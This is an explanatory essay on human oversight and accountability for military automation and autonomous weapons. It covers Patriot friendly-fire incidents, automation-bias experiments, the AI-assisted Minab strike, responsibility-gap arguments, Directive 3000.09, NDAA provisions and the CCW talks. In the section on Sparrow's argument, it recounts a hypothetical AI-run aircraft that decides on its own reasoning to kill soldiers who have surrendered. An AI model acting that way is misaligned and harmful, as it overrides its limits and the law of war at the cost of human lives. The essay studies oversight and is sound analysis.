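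On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. By Hawley's account, the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes the interceptor's own seeker, while searching for the nonexistent missile, found an F/A-18 returning to its carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

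US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, gave a different account of the accident in a summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In this version, one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the aircraft for a missile and decided that the battery itself was the target. The batteries and the centre grew more confident as they heard each other's reports, and the centre ordered two launches.

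The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's explains why the operators saw a missile, which Central Command's summary did not. In his version, the second look failed because the command that ended the pause also fired the weapon. In Central Command's, it failed because three groups made the same mistake and took their agreement as confirmation. Agreement had also made a false report more convincing on the USS *Vincennes*.

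### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that real targets were rare. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, almost certainly stopping all of them, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the system had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. Even with the system right about 99.99% of flights, a crew would have been unwise to trust an alarm. In fact, two of the 11 American engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft.

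The board thought the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but fitted the war in Iraq poorly. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted better links between air defence systems, safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to the identification system, which had already performed badly in many exercises. The head of the RAF's Strike Command added that every aircraft should have its identification signal checked after take-off, and that Tornado cockpits should show a warning for every way the equipment could fail.

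Poor training was a large part of the problem. According to an Army briefing quoted in GovExec's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. The Army's board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to "such a limited standard". The Army had also put inexperienced people in key posts.

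Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's review, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned about such problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. He came to believe that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the crew's role in the manual.

The Army later added oversight to its firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. In tests of new software a few years after the accidents, crews still made similar errors far too often. In 2017, Hawley wrote that crews still made these errors when a test departed from its script, and that soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient.

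The Air Force had responded more drastically after a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, forbidding the batteries to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again in the campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so nobody found out how much the restriction would have weakened the defence against them.

### Experiments on automation bias

The Patriot crews are an extreme case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People may follow a machine's bad advice, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alert. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the best-known military experiment, studied the first kind of error in 9,000 adults from nine countries.

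After five practice rounds, each participant had to identify ten partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, which was described as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing and training. Whether the recommendation was correct varied at random.

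In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of changing was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

The pattern is plausible, but changing an answer is not necessarily a sign of bias, because someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a well-tested system. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than chance.

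The same doubt affects the newer comparison by Kahn and colleagues, in which West Point cadets were misled less often than 702 members of the public. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds with advice, against 23% for the public, but they were also much better at the task (77% correct in practice, against 52%) and so needed the advice less. The cadets' other results are harder to explain by skill. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was a person or a machine, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as thoroughly tested. The public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. An armed force would want its supervisors to trust an adviser according to how well it has been tested.

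People may also take more care when the work is their own. Of the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real job, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. This is encouraging for the team ashore. But the Patriot crews were doing their real job with lives at stake, and their training and lack of time still led them to trust the system.

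Supervisors may perform worse as the software improves. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A team that has watched the boats make 300 good decisions will probably check the next one less closely.

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed. Kahn and colleagues count the *Vincennes* as an example, because the crew trusted its own mistaken judgement over the ship's system. In the strait, a supervisor who has seen twenty suspected mines turn out to be anchors might call the boats back from a real one. Hawley warns that if many ballistic missiles arrive together, operators who hold the system back could be overwhelmed. Telling supervisors to be more sceptical would therefore prevent some errors but cause others.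 They need to know when the software tends to be wrong. Patriot's operators, for example, needed to know that it could mistake aircraft for missiles.

### Targeting in the war with Iran

American forces used Maven in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven supports decisions that humans approve, and is not an autonomous weapon.

Kahn and colleagues cite reports that Maven brought commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. They call such software a key part of how American forces could attack thousands of Iranian targets in a short time. One person approving 1,000 targets in a day, without sleep, would have 86 seconds for each. The actual time per target was different, because armed forces share this work among many people and can prepare targets before a war. Still, careful checking at such a pace would take a lot of people.

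On the first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children were killed.

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March into a strike on a school in Iran and interviewed service members involved, but it delayed a review of the intelligence, according to CNN reporting published in The Jerusalem Post as *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October, which left AI's role in the strike unresolved, according to EconoTimes.

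Most of what the public knows about AI's part therefore comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which cited officials involved in the unpublished review. Those officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a strongly partisan newsletter. Its headline names only AI, but its summary lists AI as one of several causes. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target.

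David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The system is meant to work that way, but Petraeus was giving his opinion, not evidence from the inquiry.

Petraeus and the officials whom Bloomberg cited could all be right. If the records still listed the site as military, software working as designed could have recommended striking it. A person who checked the recommendation against the same records would have had no reason to object. In that case, asking whether a human approved the strike is less useful than asking whether anyone looked at a recent picture of the site, and whether the staff cuts had removed the people who would have done so.

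Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that a person placed at the end of such a process may only appear to be in control, because people have already shaped the result when they prepared the data. Witnesses similarly told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

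### Remedies and their evidence

Independent checks have the best support, provided they use different information. If two people each miss one bad decision in ten, for unrelated reasons, both will miss only one in a hundred, but if they are looking at the same false track, the second person adds almost nothing. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs against automation bias get people to think critically about the output and verify it independently. For the boats, this could mean asking the supply ship's captain what the ship's own radar shows before approving a smaller escort.

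The evidence for forced delay is mixed. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but the standby rule did not save the F/A-18. A delay helps if new information is likely to arrive during it and the command to get ready is separate from the command to act. It also has to be short compared with the time the threat allows. Making a boat wait 2 minutes before it leaves to look for a mine does little harm when the ferries don't sail until morning, but the same wait would use up a third of the time available against the fast craft.

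The case for fewer alerts is based more on arithmetic than on trials. If software combined four alerts with the same cause into one, the supervisor might finish in 2 or 3 minutes instead of 8. But supervisors are unlikely to look for problems that the software has filtered out, and a very quiet watch brings back General Vane's boredom. Grouping related alerts is therefore safer than hiding them.

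Better displays can help, but adding an explanation to each recommendation may not. Kahn and colleagues report that explanations that are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. Showing the state of the machine and the age of its information is more promising. According to Hawley, the officer who brought the launchers to ready either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot. A prominent warning that the next command would fire a missile might have stopped him. Putting a date on a satellite image is just as simple, but it helps only if the person approving the target has time to ask for a newer image.

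The evidence supports rehearsal more than displays, but the kind of rehearsal matters. The Patriot crews had completed their training, and its drills taught them to trust the system. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board wanted confusing scenarios with surprises that crews had not been briefed on. The cadets' results also suggest but do not prove that education helps. But Hawley thinks simulators struggle to prepare people for the extreme situations in which they are most needed. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, sensibly recommend combining training with changes to design and procedures.

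Even with all of these, Hawley considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. That pessimism seems justified when supervisors have a minute or less to act, and less so for a slow patrol with a working radio. But the commander of the eight boats should not rely on the team's power to reverse a change. If moving one boat off the escort would be acceptable only because someone ashore might call it back in time, the order should require approval before the boat leaves.

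## Who answers for a decision that was delegated to a machine?

Suppose that on the third night, with the radio link down, one of the four escort boats leaves the supply ship to examine a suspected mine. Half an hour later, an armed speedboat attacks the ship from the side the boat had been guarding and kills three of the crew. The suspected mine turns out to be an anchor. The sailors' families ask who decided to leave the ship less protected, and the navy cannot name anyone who made that decision that night.

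Holding people responsible can mean making them explain what happened, blaming them, making them pay compensation or convicting them of a crime. Many disagreements about who is responsible for a machine's decision come from mixing these up.

### Sparrow's argument

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), he argued that no human can be responsible for such a machine's behaviour because nobody can predict it. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to weapons. He imagines an AI-run aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The bombing is not a malfunction, because the aircraft's software had detected the surrender and had a reason to kill the soldiers, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes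 charge.

Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commander or the machine itself. The programmers may not be to blame if they warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong people. If it learns from experience, it may also do things they could neither predict nor control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander accepted a risk by sending the weapon, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will go astray. But Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence its actions without determining them. The machine cannot be punished, he argues, because punishment has to make the guilty party suffer and a machine cannot suffer. A machine that could suffer would deserve the same concern as a soldier, so sending it to war would be no better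 than sending a soldier.

The argument also depends on the premise that a just war requires someone to bear responsibility for the deaths. If nobody does, Sparrow writes, we treat our enemies like vermin and leave their relatives with no answer. He accepts that accidents happen, so he objects specifically to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. An armed force could blame the commander anyway, but that would be unfair.

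The most doubtful premise is that the more autonomy a machine has, the less responsibility other people bear for what it does. Sparrow supports it with the example of child soldiers, whose choices adults do not control but who understand too little to deserve blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same example. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and sent them to kill, is plainly responsible for those killings. Simpson and Müller think it negligent to give a dangerous job to someone not competent to do it. This seems right, and the law goes further, since an officer can be liable when adult soldiers, who have more autonomy than any machine, commit crimes.

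Present machines may also lack the autonomy the argument needs. Sparrow himself compares existing weapons to other long-range weapons that may go astray. Simpson and Müller tentatively suggest that people lose responsibility for a system only when it can choose its own ends. The boats' software falls well short of that, because it pursues three tasks with weights that planners chose. A language-model planner that sets its own sub-goals is closer, though it still works towards a purpose that somebody gave it.

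### Blaming the commander, or sharing the blame

The simplest reply to Sparrow is that the commander answers for the decision to deploy. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, compares the commander to a warship captain who is asleep when her crew negligently causes a collision. The US Navy relieves her of command because she was supposed to build a crew that acts responsibly without her. In the strait, the commander signed an order that let two named escorts leave in these circumstances, so the families at least know who to hold responsible.

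Holding a commander responsible under this principle does not show that the commander did anything wrong. If the commander tested the boats and set sensible limits, and the software then did something the tests gave no sign of, dismissal might keep other officers careful but would be weak evidence that this one had acted badly. Sparrow's objection that such punishment is unfair has some force here, and more if the penalty is prison. Armed forces also do not always follow the principle. Captain Rogers, for example, kept command of the *Vincennes*.

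Others want to share responsibility more widely. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem. Simpson and Müller describe how sharing might work by comparing weapons with bridges. Public officials decide how strong a bridge must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If a bridge meant for 5 tonnes collapses under a 7-tonne lorry, the driver is to blame. Similarly, a government would set how reliably an autonomous weapon must spare civilians, engineers would have to meet that standard, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions it was built for.

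If everyone does their part, some deaths may be nobody's fault, as when a bridge collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years. Simpson and Müller accept this gap in responsibility only if the weapon puts civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that risk is as low as the technology allows. Someone may still owe compensation, as a drug company may for the side effects of a drug it was right to sell.

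This is a better account than Sparrow's of how people deal with dangerous machines, but it requires a government to state how many wrongful deaths it will tolerate. Simpson and Müller give the example of a robot that attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants, and few ministers would want to defend that number in public. Blame shared among many people can also shrink to nothing. Several separate failures led a Patriot crew to shoot down the Tornado, yet the American investigation found no negligence. If outdated records contributed to the Minab strike, its causes may be spread just as widely. Filler adds that senior leaders can claim not to know how a system works, which shifts blame down to the operators.

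Wood denies that there is a gap in responsibility when the person releasing a weapon understands it and sets proper limits beforehand. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building to stop enemies firing from it cannot steer the fragments, but is still responsible if they hit civilians. Wood is more worried about software that only gives advice, because people who defer to it stop making the decision themselves. On this view, a supervisor ashore who approves every suggestion without looking has less claim to have made the decision than a commander who set careful limits and then lost contact. The grenade comparison works well for known dangers, but less well for a kind of harm nobody foresaw, because the commander may then have been in control, in Wood's sense, without being at fault.

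### Command responsibility in law

SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* complained in 2022 that the policy debate had paid little attention to how, in practice, anyone would hold people responsible for violations. A commander who deliberately turns a weapon on civilians is easy to deal with, because the commander has committed the crime personally. Command responsibility is for commanders who did not order a crime but failed to deal with it. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, set out its main elements under the treaty that created the International Criminal Court:

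- The commander had effective control over the subordinates who committed the crime.
- The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to.
- The commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, punish it or refer it to investigators.

Courts differ over what a commander has to know. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required that the commander had information that would have given notice. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, its appeal judges held that "knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice" (quoted in Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*). The International Criminal Court's "should have known" test is broader and can cover a commander who neglected to find out. But Malik and colleagues point out that a machine may act so fast that there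 is no warning before the harm is done.

Machines also fit the other elements badly. A war crime normally requires a guilty mind, which a machine does not have, and a commander cannot court-martial a machine. Buchan and Tsagourias nevertheless want to treat an autonomous cyber weapon as a subordinate, because it works within a system of command and a commander can often monitor or withdraw it. They argue that "crime" here need only mean a wrongful act. If a soldier with a mental impairment kills civilians, a commander who could have prevented it is still liable. They also note that the treaty uses the word "repress", which can include repairing a weapon or taking it out of service.

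Reading "repress" this way seems reasonable, but dropping the requirement of a guilty mind creates a problem. A deliberate attack on civilians and an honest mistake can look alike from outside, and the law separates them largely by what the attacker knew and intended. Without that test, a court would need some other way to tell a machine's crimes from its accidents. Buchan and Tsagourias also accept that a commander has no command responsibility for a rogue weapon that pursues a goal of its own, although that is when people would most want somebody to answer for it.

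They reply, sensibly, that a reasonable commander would not release an untested weapon where nobody can control or predict it. But they note that the court does not treat recklessness as enough to convict someone of committing a crime directly, so releasing the weapon may not be an international crime either. A commander who released a weapon knowing that it might kill civilians, but not intending that, could therefore escape conviction by both routes. This gap is narrower than Sparrow's, since the commander is clearly to blame and the difficulty is finding an offence. National military law can fill part of it by punishing neglect of duty.

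None of this settles who answers for the escort boat, which attacked nobody. The enemy killed the sailors. The case resembles the *Stark*, where the navy had to decide whether its own officers had done their jobs. Much of the harm from reprioritisation will probably also come from a machine being in the wrong place, with no war crime for a commander to have prevented.

### Adapting the law

Corn would move the focus of liability from the field commander to the officials who approve the weapon. These officials see the test results and can refuse to buy, whereas the commander mostly has to trust that somebody checked. Corn admits that the doctrine rests on command, which procurement officials rarely have, and would make them liable only for objectively foreseeable failures. The proposal would give them a strong reason to demand good tests. But an official who approved the boats three years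 ago could hardly have foreseen this commander's weights or this strait, so the commander would still have to answer for those.

Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, proposes in *Command Responsibility* to change the weapons and leave the law largely as it is. Miller defines meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to command responsibly. The commander must be able to understand what the weapon can do and explain it to the force, limit at least where and when it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected.

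Miller argues that harm is unforeseeable only the first time it happens. After the first accident, the commander has to report it, have somebody find the cause and act to prevent another. A commander who carries on as before can be criminally liable for what follows. This rule works well for a fault that recurs in the same form. However, all eight boats run the same software, so the first accident could involve the whole fleet, and every update could bring a new kind of accident. A commander who has had five different surprises should conclude that the system is unpredictable.

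### What the state owes

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under the international rules on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the conduct of the state. Malik and colleagues therefore think it does not matter for this purpose whether a person or a machine carried out the act. The much stricter test of control that lawyers sometimes use instead is for groups outside the state, such as rebels it has armed.

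A state is legally responsible only if it has broken an international obligation, and an attack that kills civilians by honest mistake may not break one. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed "war torts" to make states answerable for the harm their autonomous weapons cause. States sometimes pay without accepting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. Such payments help the families but do little to establish who made the mistake.

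### Blame for refusing a machine

Fear of blame could also lead commanders to reject systems that would save lives. Filler argues that a commander who chooses a familiar but less discriminating human process over a more precise, tightly constrained AI system is not innocent, because the commander has accepted avoidable deaths for the sake of moral safety. Similarly, Miller writes that when two methods would bring the same military advantage, the law requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians less, and a very reliable autonomous weapon might be that method.

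The charge depends on how good the evidence is, especially as Filler is describing systems that are "less proven" than the human alternative. Suppose human crews attack the wrong target 3% of the time. By the arithmetic used for the boats' trials, about 100 correct decisions in a row would be fairly good evidence that the software was better than the crews in conditions like those of the test. A commander would then need a good reason to refuse it, whereas refusing it after six successful trials would just be careful. Filler also accepts that a simpler, more predictable system may be preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands.

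People are less likely to notice the victims of a decision not to delegate. If a commander orders autonomous minehunting boats to stop whenever their communications link fails, and a ferry hits a mine the boats would have found, investigators will probably examine the mine and may never ask about the order.

### What an inquiry would need

Because the *Vincennes*'s system had recorded the airliner's altitude, the inquiry could establish that the plane had been climbing. An autonomous boat can record much more, including the options it rejected. Filler thinks such records can make it easier to hold people to account than relying on human memory does, but warns that being able to trace a decision is not the same as having someone answer for it.

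To find out why the escort boat left, investigators would need:

- the order, weights and limits in force that night, with the name of whoever approved each one
- the exact version of the software, its test results and a note of who had seen them
- the raw sonar signal as well as the label "possible mine"
- every option the software compared, with its estimates and scores
- the messages each boat sent and received, timed by clocks that agree
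- what the team ashore saw and did before the link failed

The boats should copy these records to one another, because the boat whose records matter most may have sunk. The names of the people who authorised an action matter as much as the data. According to Malik and colleagues, there is strong technical evidence of who made Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. But no public record identifies the unit or commander that authorised its use.

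With the same software and data, investigators could rerun the decision and change one number at a time. Suppose the logged gain was 1.8 and the loss was 0.5, as in the earlier calculation. Doubling the escort's weight from 10 to 20 would raise the loss only to 1.0, so the boat would still have left. But correcting the supply ship's chance of getting through without the boat from 0.90 to 0.75 would have made the boat stay. The faulty estimate explains the decision better than the weight does. A language-model planner would be harder to examine because it has no such numbers to change. Miller concludes that if investigators cannot explain what a weapon did, the commander will probably have to restrict it severely or stop using it.

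Who has to answer depends on what else the records show.

| Finding | Who has to answer |
| --- | --- |
| The commander knew from tests that the software underestimated the danger to the ship | The commander |
| The tests showed this, but nobody told the commander | Whoever should have passed on the results |
| Another boat had detected an armed vessel 20 minutes earlier, but its message did not get through | The planners, if they never tested the rule about armed vessels with messages missing |
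| An update had changed the estimates, and nobody repeated the tests | The official who approved the update |
| The boat was not one of the two that the order allowed to leave | The engineers and testers responsible for making the software obey its limits |
| The tests were thorough, the estimates were reasonable and the boat kept to the order | The commander, for accepting the risk, though perhaps without blame |

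In the last case, the navy could tell the families that the commander had accepted a smaller escort for the sake of the ferry passengers, and had told the supply ship's captain before anyone sailed. The families might still think the decision was wrong, but they would know that the commander had made it.

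## What oversight do laws, policies and treaties require?

No treaty or statute set how many of the eight boats the commander had to keep with the supply ship. The rules are much stricter once a machine attacks something. So suppose the boats carry guns and their software is allowed to fire at craft that attack them or the ship.

### The law of attack

The law of armed conflict places three main duties on anyone who attacks. Most states have accepted them in a 1977 treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty, but it accepts the basic duties as custom that binds every state.

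The first duty is distinction, which allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Precaution requires attackers, when preparing an attack, to do everything feasible to check what the target is, to choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians, and to give warning where circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

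International humanitarian law defines an attack as any act of violence against the enemy, including one in defence. An autonomous boat that fires at an approaching speedboat to defend itself is therefore attacking it, and its software has to distinguish an armed speedboat from one that is only smuggling goods.

Proportionality is harder to program than distinction because it requires weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and the law gives no common unit for comparing them. Software can estimate how many people are near a target, but the value of sinking the target depends on the wider plan. A commander can avoid delegating this judgement to software by setting a cautious limit beforehand, for example that no boat may fire if a civilian vessel is within 500 metres of the line of fire.

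A commander's sound assessment can stop being valid when a boat's task changes. Suppose the commander allowed the boats to fire around the supply ship, in open water that civilian traffic had been warned to avoid. One boat then leaves for the ferry channel, where a speedboat attacks it. A ferry with 200 passengers may now be behind the target. The military advantage of firing is also smaller, because the gun is protecting an uncrewed boat rather than a ship's crew. Firing on the speedboat could therefore be unlawful in the channel, even if it would have been lawful beside the supply ship.

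Most of the treaty's precautions are addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and under the Pentagon's law of war manual, too, these duties fall on people, not on weapons. If the boats have been out of contact for two days, the people who decided on an attack are those who released the boats. They therefore have to assess every combination of place and task in which the software might fire. Three tasks in four stretches of water would give them twelve situations to assess. A commander who has assessed only some of these can have the guns lock when a boat enters any of the others.

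Armed forces also have a wider duty to take constant care to spare civilians in all "military operations", not only in attacks. According to the Red Cross's commentary on the treaty, operations include movements and manoeuvres, so this duty could apply to the choice between escorting a ship and searching a ferry channel. A navy that set the weights without considering the ferries might be in breach even if no boat fired a shot. But states have said little about what constant care requires in practice, and it would be difficult to work out from this duty how many boats should search for mines.

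### Directive 3000.09

The American directive on autonomous weapons adds procedures to these duties. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The vagueness is partly deliberate. In a paper for the Geneva talks, American officials explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the function within a weapon. They added that people need not control the weapon by hand, as long as they are involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

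That explanation fits a missile better than it fits the boats. When someone launches a missile at a ship, a person has already decided all four questions, but software on armed boats that reorder their own tasks decides some of the "where" and the "why" after the boats leave port.

Other parts of the directive are more exact. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Its controls must be understandable to trained operators, show the state of the system and offer a clear way to switch its functions on and off. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses its communications link, it must not choose targets that no authorised operator has selected.

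Many autonomous weapons must also pass two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before the forces receive them. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

Apart from semi-autonomous weapons, the directive exempts three groups from this review:

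- weapons that defend crewed ships and occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they aim at equipment, not people
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, on the same two conditions
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

A gun that protects the boat carrying it seems to belong to the second group while the team ashore is watching. It fits less well when it protects the supply ship, or when the attacking speedboat has people aboard. A gun designed to keep choosing targets after the link fails would be hard to describe as supervised, and this is the main reason the navy should expect to send the armed boats through the review.

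The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review of the weapon. A waiver may be reasonable in a war, when a useful weapon could otherwise arrive too late, but it also removes senior scrutiny when forces are in the greatest hurry.

A later version of an approved weapon can need a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or intended missions differ substantially from the original's. For example, if reviewers approved boats to escort, search and watch, the boats can switch between those tasks under that approval, but the navy may need a new one if it later lets them pursue submarines. Reviewers should therefore consider the whole list of tasks and the most dangerous order in which the software could put them.

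The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update that the White House ordered, so the 2023 version remains the reference.

### What Congress has asked for

The directive is the department's own policy, and a defence secretary can rewrite it. So far, Congress has mostly required the department to disclose what it does. The defence act for 2024 requires notice of changes to the directive, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 also requires the department to notify the defence committees when it waives the directive's requirements. These laws don't let the committees stop a waiver, but officials may be slower to grant one if they know they will have to explain it.

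In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to go further in its draft of the act for 2027. The draft would put the phrase about appropriate human judgment and the existing review process into law, and specify what systems must have. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

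| The Senate committee's requirement | What the armed boats would need |
| --- | --- |
| Human operators can supervise the system | A team ashore or on a nearby ship, with a working link |
| People can intervene or end its operation | A recall order, and a planned response for boats that cannot receive it |
| A fail-safe allows manual control | A way to steer each boat and hold its fire by radio |
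| Controllers get adequate monitoring data | Each boat's position, task and sensor readings |
| The system keeps records of target selection data and logic | The reasons the software chose one speedboat and not another |

The requirements could mean that a system must *allow* supervision, or that somebody must be supervising it all the time. If they require constant supervision, a navy could not send armed boats anywhere an enemy might jam the link. It is more natural to read them as requiring only that supervision be possible, since they describe how a system is built. But a navy could then build boats that can be recalled and use them where a recall order was unlikely to reach them. Adding a maximum time out of contact would prevent this, and the limit could vary with the weapon.

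The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to make sure that the systems work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and are robust enough to minimize failures. The Arms Control Association points out that the same year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Commanders get most of their evidence for trusting the boats from testing, so a strict legal standard with few people to apply it could be less useful than the present policy.

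The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be its most useful provision for systems that retask themselves. If all four escorts had decided to leave the supply ship and a late message had stopped them, nobody would have been hurt, so there would have been no ordinary accident investigation. The repository could alert everyone using the same software to the case. But someone would first have to recognise it as a near miss, and a boat that leaves the supply ship for bad reasons but within its orders may appear to be working normally.

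The committee's text would forbid the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The ban would not cover the choice of nuclear targets, as Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. A president could therefore keep the decision to launch but rely on software for the list of targets. The record of automation bias suggests that keeping the final decision is a weaker safeguard when software has supplied the options.

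The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and released the final version on 8 December, according to Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on standards for autonomous weapons that protect against small drones. A committee draft is not binding, so anyone planning to rely on the June requirements should check them against the final text.

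### Ten years of talks in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and restricts weapons such as incendiaries and booby traps. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army routinely used them. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons hope to repeat this.

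According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, the group of government experts had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". The experts could therefore write rules without deciding whether those rules would be legally binding.

The key phrase in their draft is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a background paper by the chair on this phrase. The wording is a compromise, since "judgement" is the American term, while many other governments and the Red Cross prefer "control". "Context-appropriate" avoids setting one level for all weapons. In practice, the draft calls for limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, much like the controls a commander would set before releasing a weapon.

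The word "context" makes the rule hard to apply to the boats, because a weapon that chooses its own tasks can move from open water into ferry traffic while its link is down. The rule makes sense for such a weapon only if people set the control to suit the most demanding context the weapon can enter, or keep the weapon out of that context until the link is restored.

The experts adopted their report on 4 September, and member states met from 16 November to decide what to do with it. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that by August more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that during the conference the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating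 one. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that 28 governments changed their minds.

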